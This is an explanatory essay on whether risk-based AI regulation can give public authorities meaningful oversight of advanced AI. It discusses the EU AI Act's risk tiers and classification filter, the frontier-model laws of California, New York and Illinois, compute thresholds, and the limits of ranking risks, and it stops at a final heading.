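# Whether risk-based AI regulation can deliver meaningful oversight of advanced AI systems

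## What risk-based regulation is and what meaningful oversight requires

Risk-based regulation matches the strictness of the rules, or the effort of the regulator, to the likelihood and severity of the harm an activity may cause. Food inspectors, environmental agencies and bank supervisors worked this way for years before legislators applied the idea to artificial intelligence. The European Union brought it to AI on a large scale with the AI Act of 2024, and South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also place heavier requirements on some AI companies or systems than on others. Whether such laws give public authorities meaningful oversight of the most advanced AI depends partly on the strengths and weaknesses of the method, which regulators in other fields had learned about well before 2024, and partly on what an authority must be able to do for its oversight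 to be meaningful.

### From inspection rounds to legal classes

Risk-based regulation got its best-known endorsement in Britain in 2005. The Chancellor had asked the businessman Philip Hampton how regulators could take up less of firms' time without lowering standards. Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, looked at 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together made more than three million inspections a year, and found that much of this effort was misdirected. The Environment Agency had to visit every licensed waste site at least quarterly, and government auditors found it inspecting a pet cemetery eight times a year. In 2002–03 local trading standards officers made over 72,000 inspections of low-risk premises but only 35,000 of high-risk ones, leaving 40 per cent of the high-risk premises unvisited. After the Environment Agency began ranking its waste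 sites by risk, its inspections fell by a third. Hampton wanted every regulator to base its enforcement on risk assessment and to inspect nobody without a reason.

Several agencies were already regulating this way before him. The Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks and insurers, had a scoring system called ARROW, which is the main case in *The emergence of risk-based regulation and the new public management* (Black, 2005). Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, legal scholars at the London School of Economics, later studied how such systems work in practice. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes the process. A regulator sets its objectives and decides how much risk it will tolerate. For each firm, it then estimates how large a harm could be and how likely it is, turns the estimates into scores, and sends its staff where the scores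 are highest. Most scores combine the danger inherent in the business with a judgement of how well the managers control that danger. By 2010 every British regulator had a statutory duty to work this way, and financial supervisors in Canada, Australia and Singapore had their own versions.

"Risk-based" can also describe how a regulatory system is designed, and the AI laws mostly rely on this meaning. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, Black distinguishes the operation of a regulatory system from its design. In operation, a regulator decides where to focus its attention, for example by inspecting some premises every six months and others every two years. In design, lawmakers decide which activities to regulate and which of those carry heavier duties. Hampton wrote about where inspectors should go, whereas the AI Act sorts the AI systems themselves. The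 European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels, from banned practices down to systems with minimal or no risk. The American state laws target the developers of the largest models.

An agency that ranks risks in its own work plan can correct a mistake by redirecting its inspectors the next month. If the ranking is in a statute, a regulator without rule-making powers has to wait for the legislature to change it, and Black and Baldwin single out the EU's law-making process as one that makes quick correction hard. Regulators of advanced AI also have far fewer firms to watch than Hampton's regulators, who rationed visits among a vast number of shops, farms and factories. Only a handful of firms can build the most capable AI models, so an authority could in principle watch every one. But it lacks people who understand the technology as well as the developers do, and a better ranking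 would not supply them.

### The case for grading duties by risk

The argument that legislators hear most is about the cost of compliance. A survey that Hampton cites found that two-person businesses spent more than six hours a month per employee on government rules and paperwork, while businesses with over 50 staff spent two. A uniform duty therefore falls hardest on small businesses, which are least able to bear it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* accounts for this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenues above $500 million.

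The second reason for risk-based regulation, and probably the best one, is that regulators never have enough staff to enforce every rule everywhere. They have to choose what to enforce, whether or not they admit it. Black recalls in The Regulatory Review that a legal services regulator reviewed its own inspections and found that its staff spent most of the summer visiting firms at the seaside. A written ranking of risks at least lets outsiders see and dispute how a regulator chooses.

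Legal certainty is a weaker argument for risk-based regulation than its defenders tend to suppose. It has some value, because a company can look up its class and know its duties. But Black credits clarity above all to uniform rules, such as a speed limit that applies whatever the state of the road. Such rules cost little to write or enforce, but they catch some harmless conduct and miss some that is dangerous. A law that sets duties by risk class is as clear as a uniform rule only where the classes are divided by something easy to measure, such as a listed use or a revenue figure, and these criteria match the actual danger only roughly.

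*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Lawmakers who cannot say what a safe model looks like can still require developers to publish safety plans and follow them. This approach is reasonable but limited, because the company that profits from a model makes the first estimate of its risk.

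### What a ranking of known risks leaves out

Ranking risks requires estimates, which depend on some record of past harm. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Britain's workplace safety regulator can count thousands of slips and trips and see which industries produce them, but nobody has comparable data on a harm that has never occurred. On a regulator's scorecard, however, a "medium" rating based on ten thousand accidents looks the same as one based on a guess.

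Black and Baldwin call the resulting failure "model myopia". Officials commit to indicators drawn from the past. Following the framework is also safest for their careers, so dangers outside it get no response. Black and Baldwin's leading example is the financial crisis of 2007–9. Links between institutions were concentrating risk, but regulators had assumed that securitisation, the bundling of loans into products that banks could sell on, spread it widely and made the system sturdier. Supervisors scored firms one at a time, so their scores could not show this concentration.

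Small risks can add up to a large one. A farmer who rinses out a milking parlour puts a little effluent into a stream, and an inspector who scores each farm separately will rate every one of them low. Black and Baldwin point out that the practice is a very large risk when scored as a whole. Black sees a possible parallel in AI. In her interview with The Regulatory Review, she compares general-purpose models to the few cloud computing companies on which much of finance relies, and thinks the models could in time become a source of systemic risk. If hundreds of products run on one model, they share its faults, but regulators applying a law that classifies each product by its use will examine those products separately.

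New York's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm that accumulates across many incidents. The RAISE Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a *single incident*. A model that helped with a hundred thousand small frauds would fall outside that definition, whatever the total loss. EU law covers more, including serious violations of fundamental rights. Neither list follows from the evidence alone, because deciding which risks to rank involves "inescapably normative and political choices", according to the abstract of *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation*.

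The financial crisis is only limited evidence against risk-based regulation, because the Financial Services Authority faced other constraints. British ministers wanted "light touch" supervision, the law required the regulator to consider the country's competitive position, and three separate bodies shared the relevant powers. Even a regulator that foresaw the crisis might have done little. Black and Baldwin therefore want to keep the approach and repair it. They discuss random inspections (which Hampton had also recommended), a standing committee on emerging risks like the one Canada's banking supervisor formed during the crisis, and "back-testing", in which a regulator returns to its old assessments a year later to see whether they were right. These repairs are sensible, and each adds a check from outside the risk ranking. Such checks are needed because a regulator can't learn from a list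 of known risks that the list is out of date.

### Models, companies and agents

The AI laws share a few terms. A *model* is a large set of numerical parameters, or weights, which a developer adjusts by training on data until the model produces useful output. A *system* is the working product built around a model, with an interface and perhaps access to other software. A *general-purpose AI model* can do many tasks and serve as the base for many products. American statutes call roughly the same thing a *foundation model*.

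*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is often confused with computing speed. New York and Illinois define a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many. In ordinary use, "frontier" means the most capable models at the time. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) use the ordinary sense in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and set no compute threshold, because they think the frontier also shifts with the tools and permissions people give a model.

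EU law distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it at work. For example, a company that trains a general-purpose model is the provider of the model, a software firm that builds a tool on it for sorting job applications is the provider of the system, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool to draw up shortlists is the deployer. An authority that talks to just one of these companies gets incomplete information, because only the model's developer can retrain the model and only the supermarket sees which applicants it turns away.

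An *AI agent* pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal, with little human intervention. A chatbot can draft a letter promising a refund, while an agent with access to the firm's accounts can pay it. The harm an agent can do depends on both the model's abilities and the access the deployer grants, so it cannot be assessed by testing the model alone.

### Five questions about an overseer

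Oversight here means the work of a public authority. It is meaningful if one can answer yes to five questions:

1. Does the rule cover the system?
2. Does the authority learn what it needs to know?
3. Can it check what it learns?
4. Does it find out about trouble in time?
5. Can it make the company change course?

Black and Baldwin list five tasks that any regulator performs: detect bad conduct, devise a response, enforce it, assess the results and modify the approach. The questions above break detection into smaller parts because AI developers hold most of the evidence and detection can fail in several ways. Assessment and modification fall under coverage, since a law will gradually stop covering the systems that matter if nobody revises its classes.

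Coverage is necessary because an authority has no legal power to demand anything about a system its law does not cover. Black and Baldwin describe an official who spots a danger that no rule addresses. She may be right about the danger and still have no legal basis for requiring the firm to act.

A regulator's right to request information is of little use if it never receives the information. Before the financial crisis, specialists in investment banks designed products and risk models that supervisors were ill-equipped to evaluate, and some regulators in other fields had no power to require information from firms. AI developers have a similar advantage over regulators because they know what their tests found and what they are doing with unreleased models. New York's law is partly meant to address this gap. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic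 risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

An authority that cannot check a company's claims has only the company's opinion of itself. Some regulators that back-tested their assessments found that their supervisors routinely overrated firms' management and controls, by about 30 per cent. This can happen even when firms are honest. When the Financial Services Authority told firms to show that they treated customers fairly, they offered customer satisfaction surveys. The firms saw no difference between a satisfied customer and one who had bought a suitable product, but the regulator did, because customers often cannot judge an investment. Checking is also a weak point for governments on AI. Qiao and colleagues assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that most were relatively well prepared in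 institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

Timing matters because information that arrives late is mainly useful for inquiries and prosecutions. Statutory deadlines can understate the delay. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but that period starts only when it has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The total delay can therefore be 72 hours plus the time the developer took to notice the incident. In the survey by Qiao and colleagues, fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

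Finally, an authority may have good information about a risk and still fail to reduce it. Hampton found a man who had been paid £60,000 to dump toxic waste and was fined only £30,000, which left him £30,000 ahead. The waste cost £167,000 to incinerate. Risk scores also don't measure how much risk enforcement would remove. In a hypothetical example from Black and Baldwin, spending £5,000 on enforcement would cut one company's risk from 80 units to 20, but another's only from 90 to 70, because the second company is badly organised and spread over many sites. A regulator following the scores would choose the second company, though the same money would remove three times as much risk at the first. Regulators also need political backing to act. The heads of the Financial Services Authority and the Bank of England both told Parliament that they would have met hostility had they tried to rein in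 the banks during the boom.

The steps depend on one another, so weaknesses compound. If each step hypothetically works 80% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, all five work together only about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). A law can therefore deliver little oversight even if each clause looks sound. Even when all five steps work, an authority with full information and ample power can still make bad decisions.

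Regulatory oversight differs from "human oversight", which in discussions of AI usually means that a person watches a system's output and can overrule it. A bank clerk who reviews an automated refusal of credit can reverse it, but she cannot find out whether the same model is failing at forty other banks or make the provider fix it. A regulator can do both, but will probably never see the individual refusal. Each needs the other to some extent, since a clerk's complaints may be the earliest sign of a general fault. Human reviewers are less effective at overseeing AI agents, which may take many steps before anyone looks.

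### The laws by December 2026

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 6 July, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start | Enforcer |
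|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems, by use; providers of general-purpose models, with more for the most capable | Nine banned practices; conformity assessment for high-risk systems; evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity for the most capable models | Eight bans February 2025; general-purpose models August 2025; ninth ban December 2026; high-risk duties later | AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other systems |
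| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports (usually within 15 days), whistleblower protection | January 2026 | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, summaries of internal-use risk, disclosure statement | January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law and can fine over disclosure statements |
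| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit and whistleblower protection | January 2027; safety framework and audit January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency also receives reports |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop or offer AI, with more for "high-impact" uses and very large models | Notice to users, labelling of AI-generated content, risk management | January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |

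The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard for the United States, which has no federal equivalent. But as of December 2026, no company had duties under the New York or Illinois law, so any evidence of how frontier rules work in practice has to come from the EU, California and South Korea.

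The laws also differ in whom they cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that the California and New York laws put duties only on model developers. A company that gives a frontier model free access to its payment systems has no duties under either law unless it trained the model. In New York, developers send incident reports to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, an online copy of the statute, that office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to report an incident or follow its safety framework. The office must consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General but need not do so. In Illinois, developers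 report to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General at the same time, so the official who can sue learns of an incident as soon as the agency does.

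## Sorting AI systems into risk tiers by their use

How the EU AI Act regulates an AI system depends mostly on what the system is for. The Act bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on a longer list, requires transparency about some others and leaves the rest almost unregulated. General-purpose models have separate rules, which depend on capability. Sorting by use works well for tools with one fixed job, such as scoring loan applications, but much less well for agents, which can take on a new job after release.

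The central term is *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, according to its own instructions, advertising and technical documents. Foreseeable misuse falls outside it by definition. The European Commission explains how it reads the term in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow them.

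### The four tiers

Article 5 contains the bans, eight of which have applied since February 2025. Two of these cover AI that manipulates people to get round their free will and AI that exploits weaknesses arising from age, disability or poverty. Another two cover social scoring and predicting crime from a personality profile alone. The other four cover scraping photographs indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases, reading emotions at work or in schools, inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, and live facial recognition by police in public places.

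The ban on live recognition has wide exceptions. Police may still use the technology, with prior permission from a court or an independent authority, to search for victims, prevent a specific and imminent threat, or find a person suspected of a listed serious crime. Smuha and Yeung (2025) object in their chapter *The European Union's AI Act* that governments can now install the cameras everywhere and switch recognition on when an exceptional case comes up. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

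High-risk systems may go on sale, but their providers will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. A system can qualify as high-risk through product safety law or a list of uses.

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The European Commission interprets the law as requiring both conditions. Medical devices and lifts are typical cases. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety, and AI in machinery now falls mainly under the EU's machinery regulation.

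Annex III, the list of uses, matters more for software sold on its own. It names uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Within each area, only the named uses count as high-risk, and the European Commission calls the list exhaustive. Under essential services, for example, the list includes systems that score a person's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud.

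Article 50 sets transparency duties, which can also apply to high-risk systems. Providers of chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or categorising them by biometric data. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move. The transparency duties therefore already apply, though generators on sale before that date had until 2 December to start marking their output.

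The Act sets no specific duties for any other system, although any company that provides or deploys AI must support its staff in learning about it. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### How a listed system can leave the high-risk tier

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. One of four conditions must hold:

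- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment on the list.

Lawyers call this the Article 6(3) filter. It never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

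The provider applies the filter to its own system. It must write down its reasons before release, register the system in an EU database and hand over its assessment if a national authority asks. The 2026 amendment kept the registration duty but removed two of the items a provider must enter. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter may be narrower than many providers expect.

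### One model in three products

In the earlier example, a software firm builds on another company's general-purpose model and sells to a supermarket chain. Its first product drafts emails. Annex III does not list correspondence, so the firm mainly has to mark the text as AI-generated.

That result depends on how the firm describes its product. Under the European Commission's draft, a system presented as useful for almost anything, without consistent limits, counts as intended for the listed uses and is therefore high-risk. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the tool shortlisting candidates. This reading could bring many general assistants into the high-risk tier, unless their providers rule out every listed use in all their documents.

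The second product reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, puts this in the high-risk tier even where recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The firm cannot lower the tier by requiring a person to approve each shortlist. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory.

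Some related recruitment tools are exempt because they perform a narrow procedural task, such as sending applicants a personalised acknowledgement, scheduling interviews, or organising CVs into a database for recruiters to search. For the CV tool, the Commission's page gives the narrow-task exemption as the reason but cites the paragraph on preparatory work. The slip is small, but it suggests that providers could also confuse the two conditions.

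The third product is an agent that does both jobs. It reads and ranks the applications and writes to the people it has chosen or turned down. The draft guidelines treat linked components as one system if together they serve a listed use, and they explicitly include agents. An email module that would be exempt by itself becomes part of a high-risk system when it works with the ranking module, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a hiring agent into harmless-looking pieces. A separate email tool that has no part in hiring is not part of the high-risk system.

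In all three cases the software firm classifies the system, and a national market surveillance authority supervises it. If the model's developer itself sold the hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise instead, with some exceptions. No authority has to approve the classification before release.

Suppose that a manager at the supermarket starts pasting CVs into the email tool and asking for the best five. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the supermarket would replace the software firm as the provider of that system. The firm would normally have to give the supermarket documentation, technical access and warnings about known faults, but the European Union's amendment lifts this obligation if the firm clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The disclaimer that keeps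 the email tool out of the high-risk tier therefore also frees the firm from helping. The supermarket would have to show that a model it did not build and cannot inspect meets the requirements. It may well not realise that it has become a provider, and unless it does and registers, the authority is unlikely to find out either.

An agent's purpose could change without anyone deciding to change it. If a manager tells a general office agent to "deal with the applications", the agent may rank them as a step toward finishing the task, even though the manager didn't ask for a ranking. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, when it cannot know every step the agent will later take. The draft's rule on broadly described systems helps because it is based on which uses are feasible and foreseeable, but the provider still has to do the classification.

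### Danger that does not come from a listed use

An agent for writing software may also be able to break into a hospital's network. Its declared purpose is programming, which Annex III does not list, so the high-risk duties do not apply, however capable the agent is. The European Commission's draft explicitly excludes a system from Annex III's high-risk category if its intended purpose includes none of the listed uses. This is the most serious limit of use-based tiers for the most advanced AI, because much of the concern about these systems is that they could cause harm through misuse or mistakes, whatever their intended purpose. The separate rules for general-purpose models exist partly to fill this gap.

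An AI system's use is a good guide to many of the harms it can cause. A model that ranks holiday photographs badly wastes a few minutes, but if the same model ranks job applicants badly, people can lose a job and may never learn why. The harm depends on the decision that follows, and a rule based on the model's capability would miss it, since even a crude scoring program can discriminate. The same is true in credit and policing, where the people affected can rarely inspect the system or refuse to deal with it. Use-based tiers attach duties to the systems used in these decisions.

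The two new bans on sexual images combine both approaches. They cover systems intended to produce such images. They also cover systems whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider therefore can't avoid the bans by advertising its image generator for something else. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents that can carry out cyberattacks, but they would first have to agree on what safeguards are adequate, which is harder for hacking than for images.

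### Sharp edges and slow lists

Any system of tiers treats some nearly identical cases differently. A tool that recommends vacancies to a jobseeker is outside Annex III if the jobseeker runs it, but high-risk if an employment agency's caseworkers do. Software that reads emotions is banned when an employer uses it on staff, apart from medical and safety uses, but only high-risk when a shop uses it on customers. A woman could lose her savings whether she takes out a personal loan or backs a loan to her company. Under the Commission's draft, a bank's system that scores her for the personal loan is high-risk, but one that scores her only as a backer is not, because the company is the main beneficiary.

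These odd boundaries come with a more predictable system. A provider that finds its product in the Commission's list of examples can plan for that classification, and officials can apply it in every member state. A free-standing test of dangerousness would have fewer odd boundaries but far more disputes. However, a company just inside the high-risk boundary has a long set of duties while one just outside has almost none, so companies have a strong incentive to describe their products as falling outside.

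Annex III can also fall behind the ways AI is used. Smuha and Yeung expect problematic systems that are missing from the list to reach the market, and doubt that the Commission will always add them. But the list is easier to amend than most statutes. The Commission must review it every year and can add uses by a *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which they can extend by three more. This partly answers the complaint about rankings fixed in law, because the list can change without reopening the whole Act.

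The Commission can add uses under the eight headings but cannot add a heading. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers does not obviously fit any of them. Unless it engages in banned manipulation or counts as a medical device, its provider mainly has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and moving it into the high-risk tier would take a new law. The Commission must also remove one of the four filter conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Such evidence is hard to get for now, because much of it would come from the records and monitoring required by the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet.

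The Commission's guidance shows how slow the regulatory process can be. Article 6 required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published its draft on 19 May, after "various delays" (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and took comments until late July. The draft is still useful because its treatment of agents and vaguely described assistants closes gaps that a plain reading of Annex III would leave open.

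### Leaving the first judgement to the provider

The filter was added after the Commission's 2021 proposal, which treated every listed system as high-risk. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed that providers should assess whether their listed systems were actually dangerous, and the Parliament kept the idea. Smuha and Yeung argue that this undermines legal certainty, which was the main reason for having a list. They also object more broadly that the Act leaves key judgements to the companies it regulates. Providers of high-risk systems also decide which remaining risks are "acceptable", although the people who would be harmed may judge those risks very differently.

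Wachter (2024) argues in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* that lobbying by large technology companies and member states led to an overreliance on self-certification, weak investigative powers, and far-reaching exceptions for both business and government.

There are practical reasons to let providers classify their own systems first. They know what their products do, and an authority that had to classify every CV tool and exam grader before release would soon have a backlog. A provider that uses the filter must also register and keep a record of its reasons, so officials can pick entries from the database, ask for the assessments and compare them with the products. This supervision can work if authorities have enough staff.

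But the registration trail covers only providers that admit their system is listed in Annex III. A provider that describes its product as outside Annex III does not use the Article 6(3) filter, and so has nothing to register under it. The Act therefore delegates more to providers through its definition of intended purpose than through Article 6(3), although the definition gets less attention. The draft guidelines let authorities disregard a description that the provider's own marketing contradicts, but an authority must first learn of the product, probably through a complaint or a news report.

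### Tiers made by negotiation

Some critics deny that the Act is truly risk-based and argue that it regulates too much in some places and too little in others. A system's tier depends on whether its use is on a list, subject to the filter, rather than on how likely or severe the harm from that particular system is. Lawmakers drew up the list with little systematic evidence about harm, and they added categories during the negotiations with little explanation. The tiers also do not weigh a system's benefits against its dangers. A simple program with fixed rules that meets the Act's broad definition of AI can fall in the same tier as an unpredictable machine-learning system, while military AI is exempt however dangerous it is.

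The description is largely fair but less damaging than it sounds, because choosing which harms to rank always involves political judgement and thin evidence is normal for a new technology. The Commission can also correct some of the results by adding uses to Annex III or removing them, and duties such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy can be applied less strictly to simple systems. The obvious remedy is to assess each system's actual risk case by case, but with thousands of products, the providers would again have to do the assessing. Meeting this objection would therefore worsen the problem that Smuha and Yeung raise, because tiers that follow each system's real risk more closely leave more judgement to the companies.

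Bargaining did more harm to the bans. Wachter describes a 36-hour session in December 2023, held under pressure because Spain wanted a deal before its Council presidency ended. Disagreement over biometrics nearly prevented one. France pushed hard for leeway for law enforcement, and Wachter suggests it was thinking of security at the 2024 Paris Olympics. The resulting text bans live facial recognition by police, with exceptions, but not identifying people from recordings afterwards. It bans crime prediction based solely on profiling, so a system that adds other evidence falls outside the ban. Negotiators also discussed barring European companies from selling banned systems abroad, but dropped the idea.

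Wachter would have banned much more, and cites a figure of about 80 per cent false matches for remote biometric identification. The figure comes from Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, and deserves some caution. Her argument does not depend on it, because a system that accurately identifies people at a protest could threaten free assembly even more than an inaccurate one.

Most biometric systems that fall outside the bans should still count as high-risk, because Annex III lists remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. This is a reasonable second line of defence, but as of December 2026 the high-risk duties do not yet apply. Until they do, these systems are subject only to the Act's transparency rules, which make exceptions for the police, and to other laws such as data protection.

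### The move to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

The European Union's stated reasons for the delay mostly concern its own preparations. Official guidance and the technical standards that tell providers in detail how to comply were late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and systems for conformity assessment. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes an earlier version of the plan, which would have started the Annex III rules six months after the Commission confirmed that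 the supporting material was ready, and no later than December 2027. The final law instead sets the start at December 2027, which gives companies certainty but means the rules will not start sooner even if the standards arrive early.

The delay has some justification. Providers cannot sensibly prove that their data are good enough if nobody has said how to measure this, and an obligation with no authority to enforce it mainly burdens conscientious providers. But public bodies and standard-setters caused much of the problem, and job applicants and borrowers bear the consequences. The amendment's preamble describes simplification "without reducing the level of protection", which is hard to accept when that protection will not exist for sixteen months.

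The treatment of older systems may matter more than the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment moved that cut-off along with the deadline. It also clarifies that one lawful sale before the cut-off protects later copies of the same type and model. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030, but private ones have no final date. Software changes often, so many products will probably lose this protection within a few years. Still, a firm that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to supermarkets without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

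## Choosing which powerful models to cover

The coding agent that could break into a hospital's network falls outside the high-risk tier because nobody sells it for a listed use. Lawmakers dealt with such cases by adding a second kind of tier, which covers models based on their capabilities, regardless of what products companies build on them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no such tier. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, during the negotiations, and a model that could write essays, code and medical advice did not fit a law organised by purpose.

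Deciding which models belong in the tier is the hard part. Ideally, a law would cover models that can do serious harm, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and experts disagree about how to test existing ones. Legislators in Europe and the United States settled on training compute as a stand-in for the ability to do harm. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and developers have to plan and pay for it in advance.

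### The European and Californian lines

Article 51 of the AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the tier if the Commission rejects the argument.

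The Commission can also add a model below the compute threshold to the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act.

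Europe's number therefore creates a presumption that a provider can try to rebut, and the Commission can also designate models below it. California instead defines a frontier model by the number alone, as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure used in President Biden's since-revoked 2023 executive order on AI. A frontier developer is anyone who "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, as the National Law Review explains, so a company can come under the law before its model is finished. No official can add a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General change the definitions by rule, but the final law only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

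California's heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors, sold nothing and trained the world's most capable model would have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that passes $500 million in March does not count as large until the following January.

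### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the compute for a planned training run with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or fragment of a word that the model reads. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are needed to make the prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so only those active parameters are counted.

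| Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Over the EU line? | Over California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |

The formula covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming and the training software strengthens the behavior that led to success. The legal totals include reinforcement learning. California counts it along with fine-tuning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide. The preamble to the EU's Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic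 training data.

These additions can determine whether a model is covered. The smallest model in the table is 10<sup>24</sup> operations short of the European line. If reinforcement learning takes two operations per parameter to generate each token and six more to learn from it, about 1.25 trillion tokens would bring the model up to the line without any change to its size or pretraining data.

Neither law counts the compute used to run a finished model. A company can give a model ten times longer to work on a problem, or run a thousand copies in parallel, and get better results without adding to the legal total. This gap matters most for agents, which may spend hours on one task.

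### How a fixed line ages

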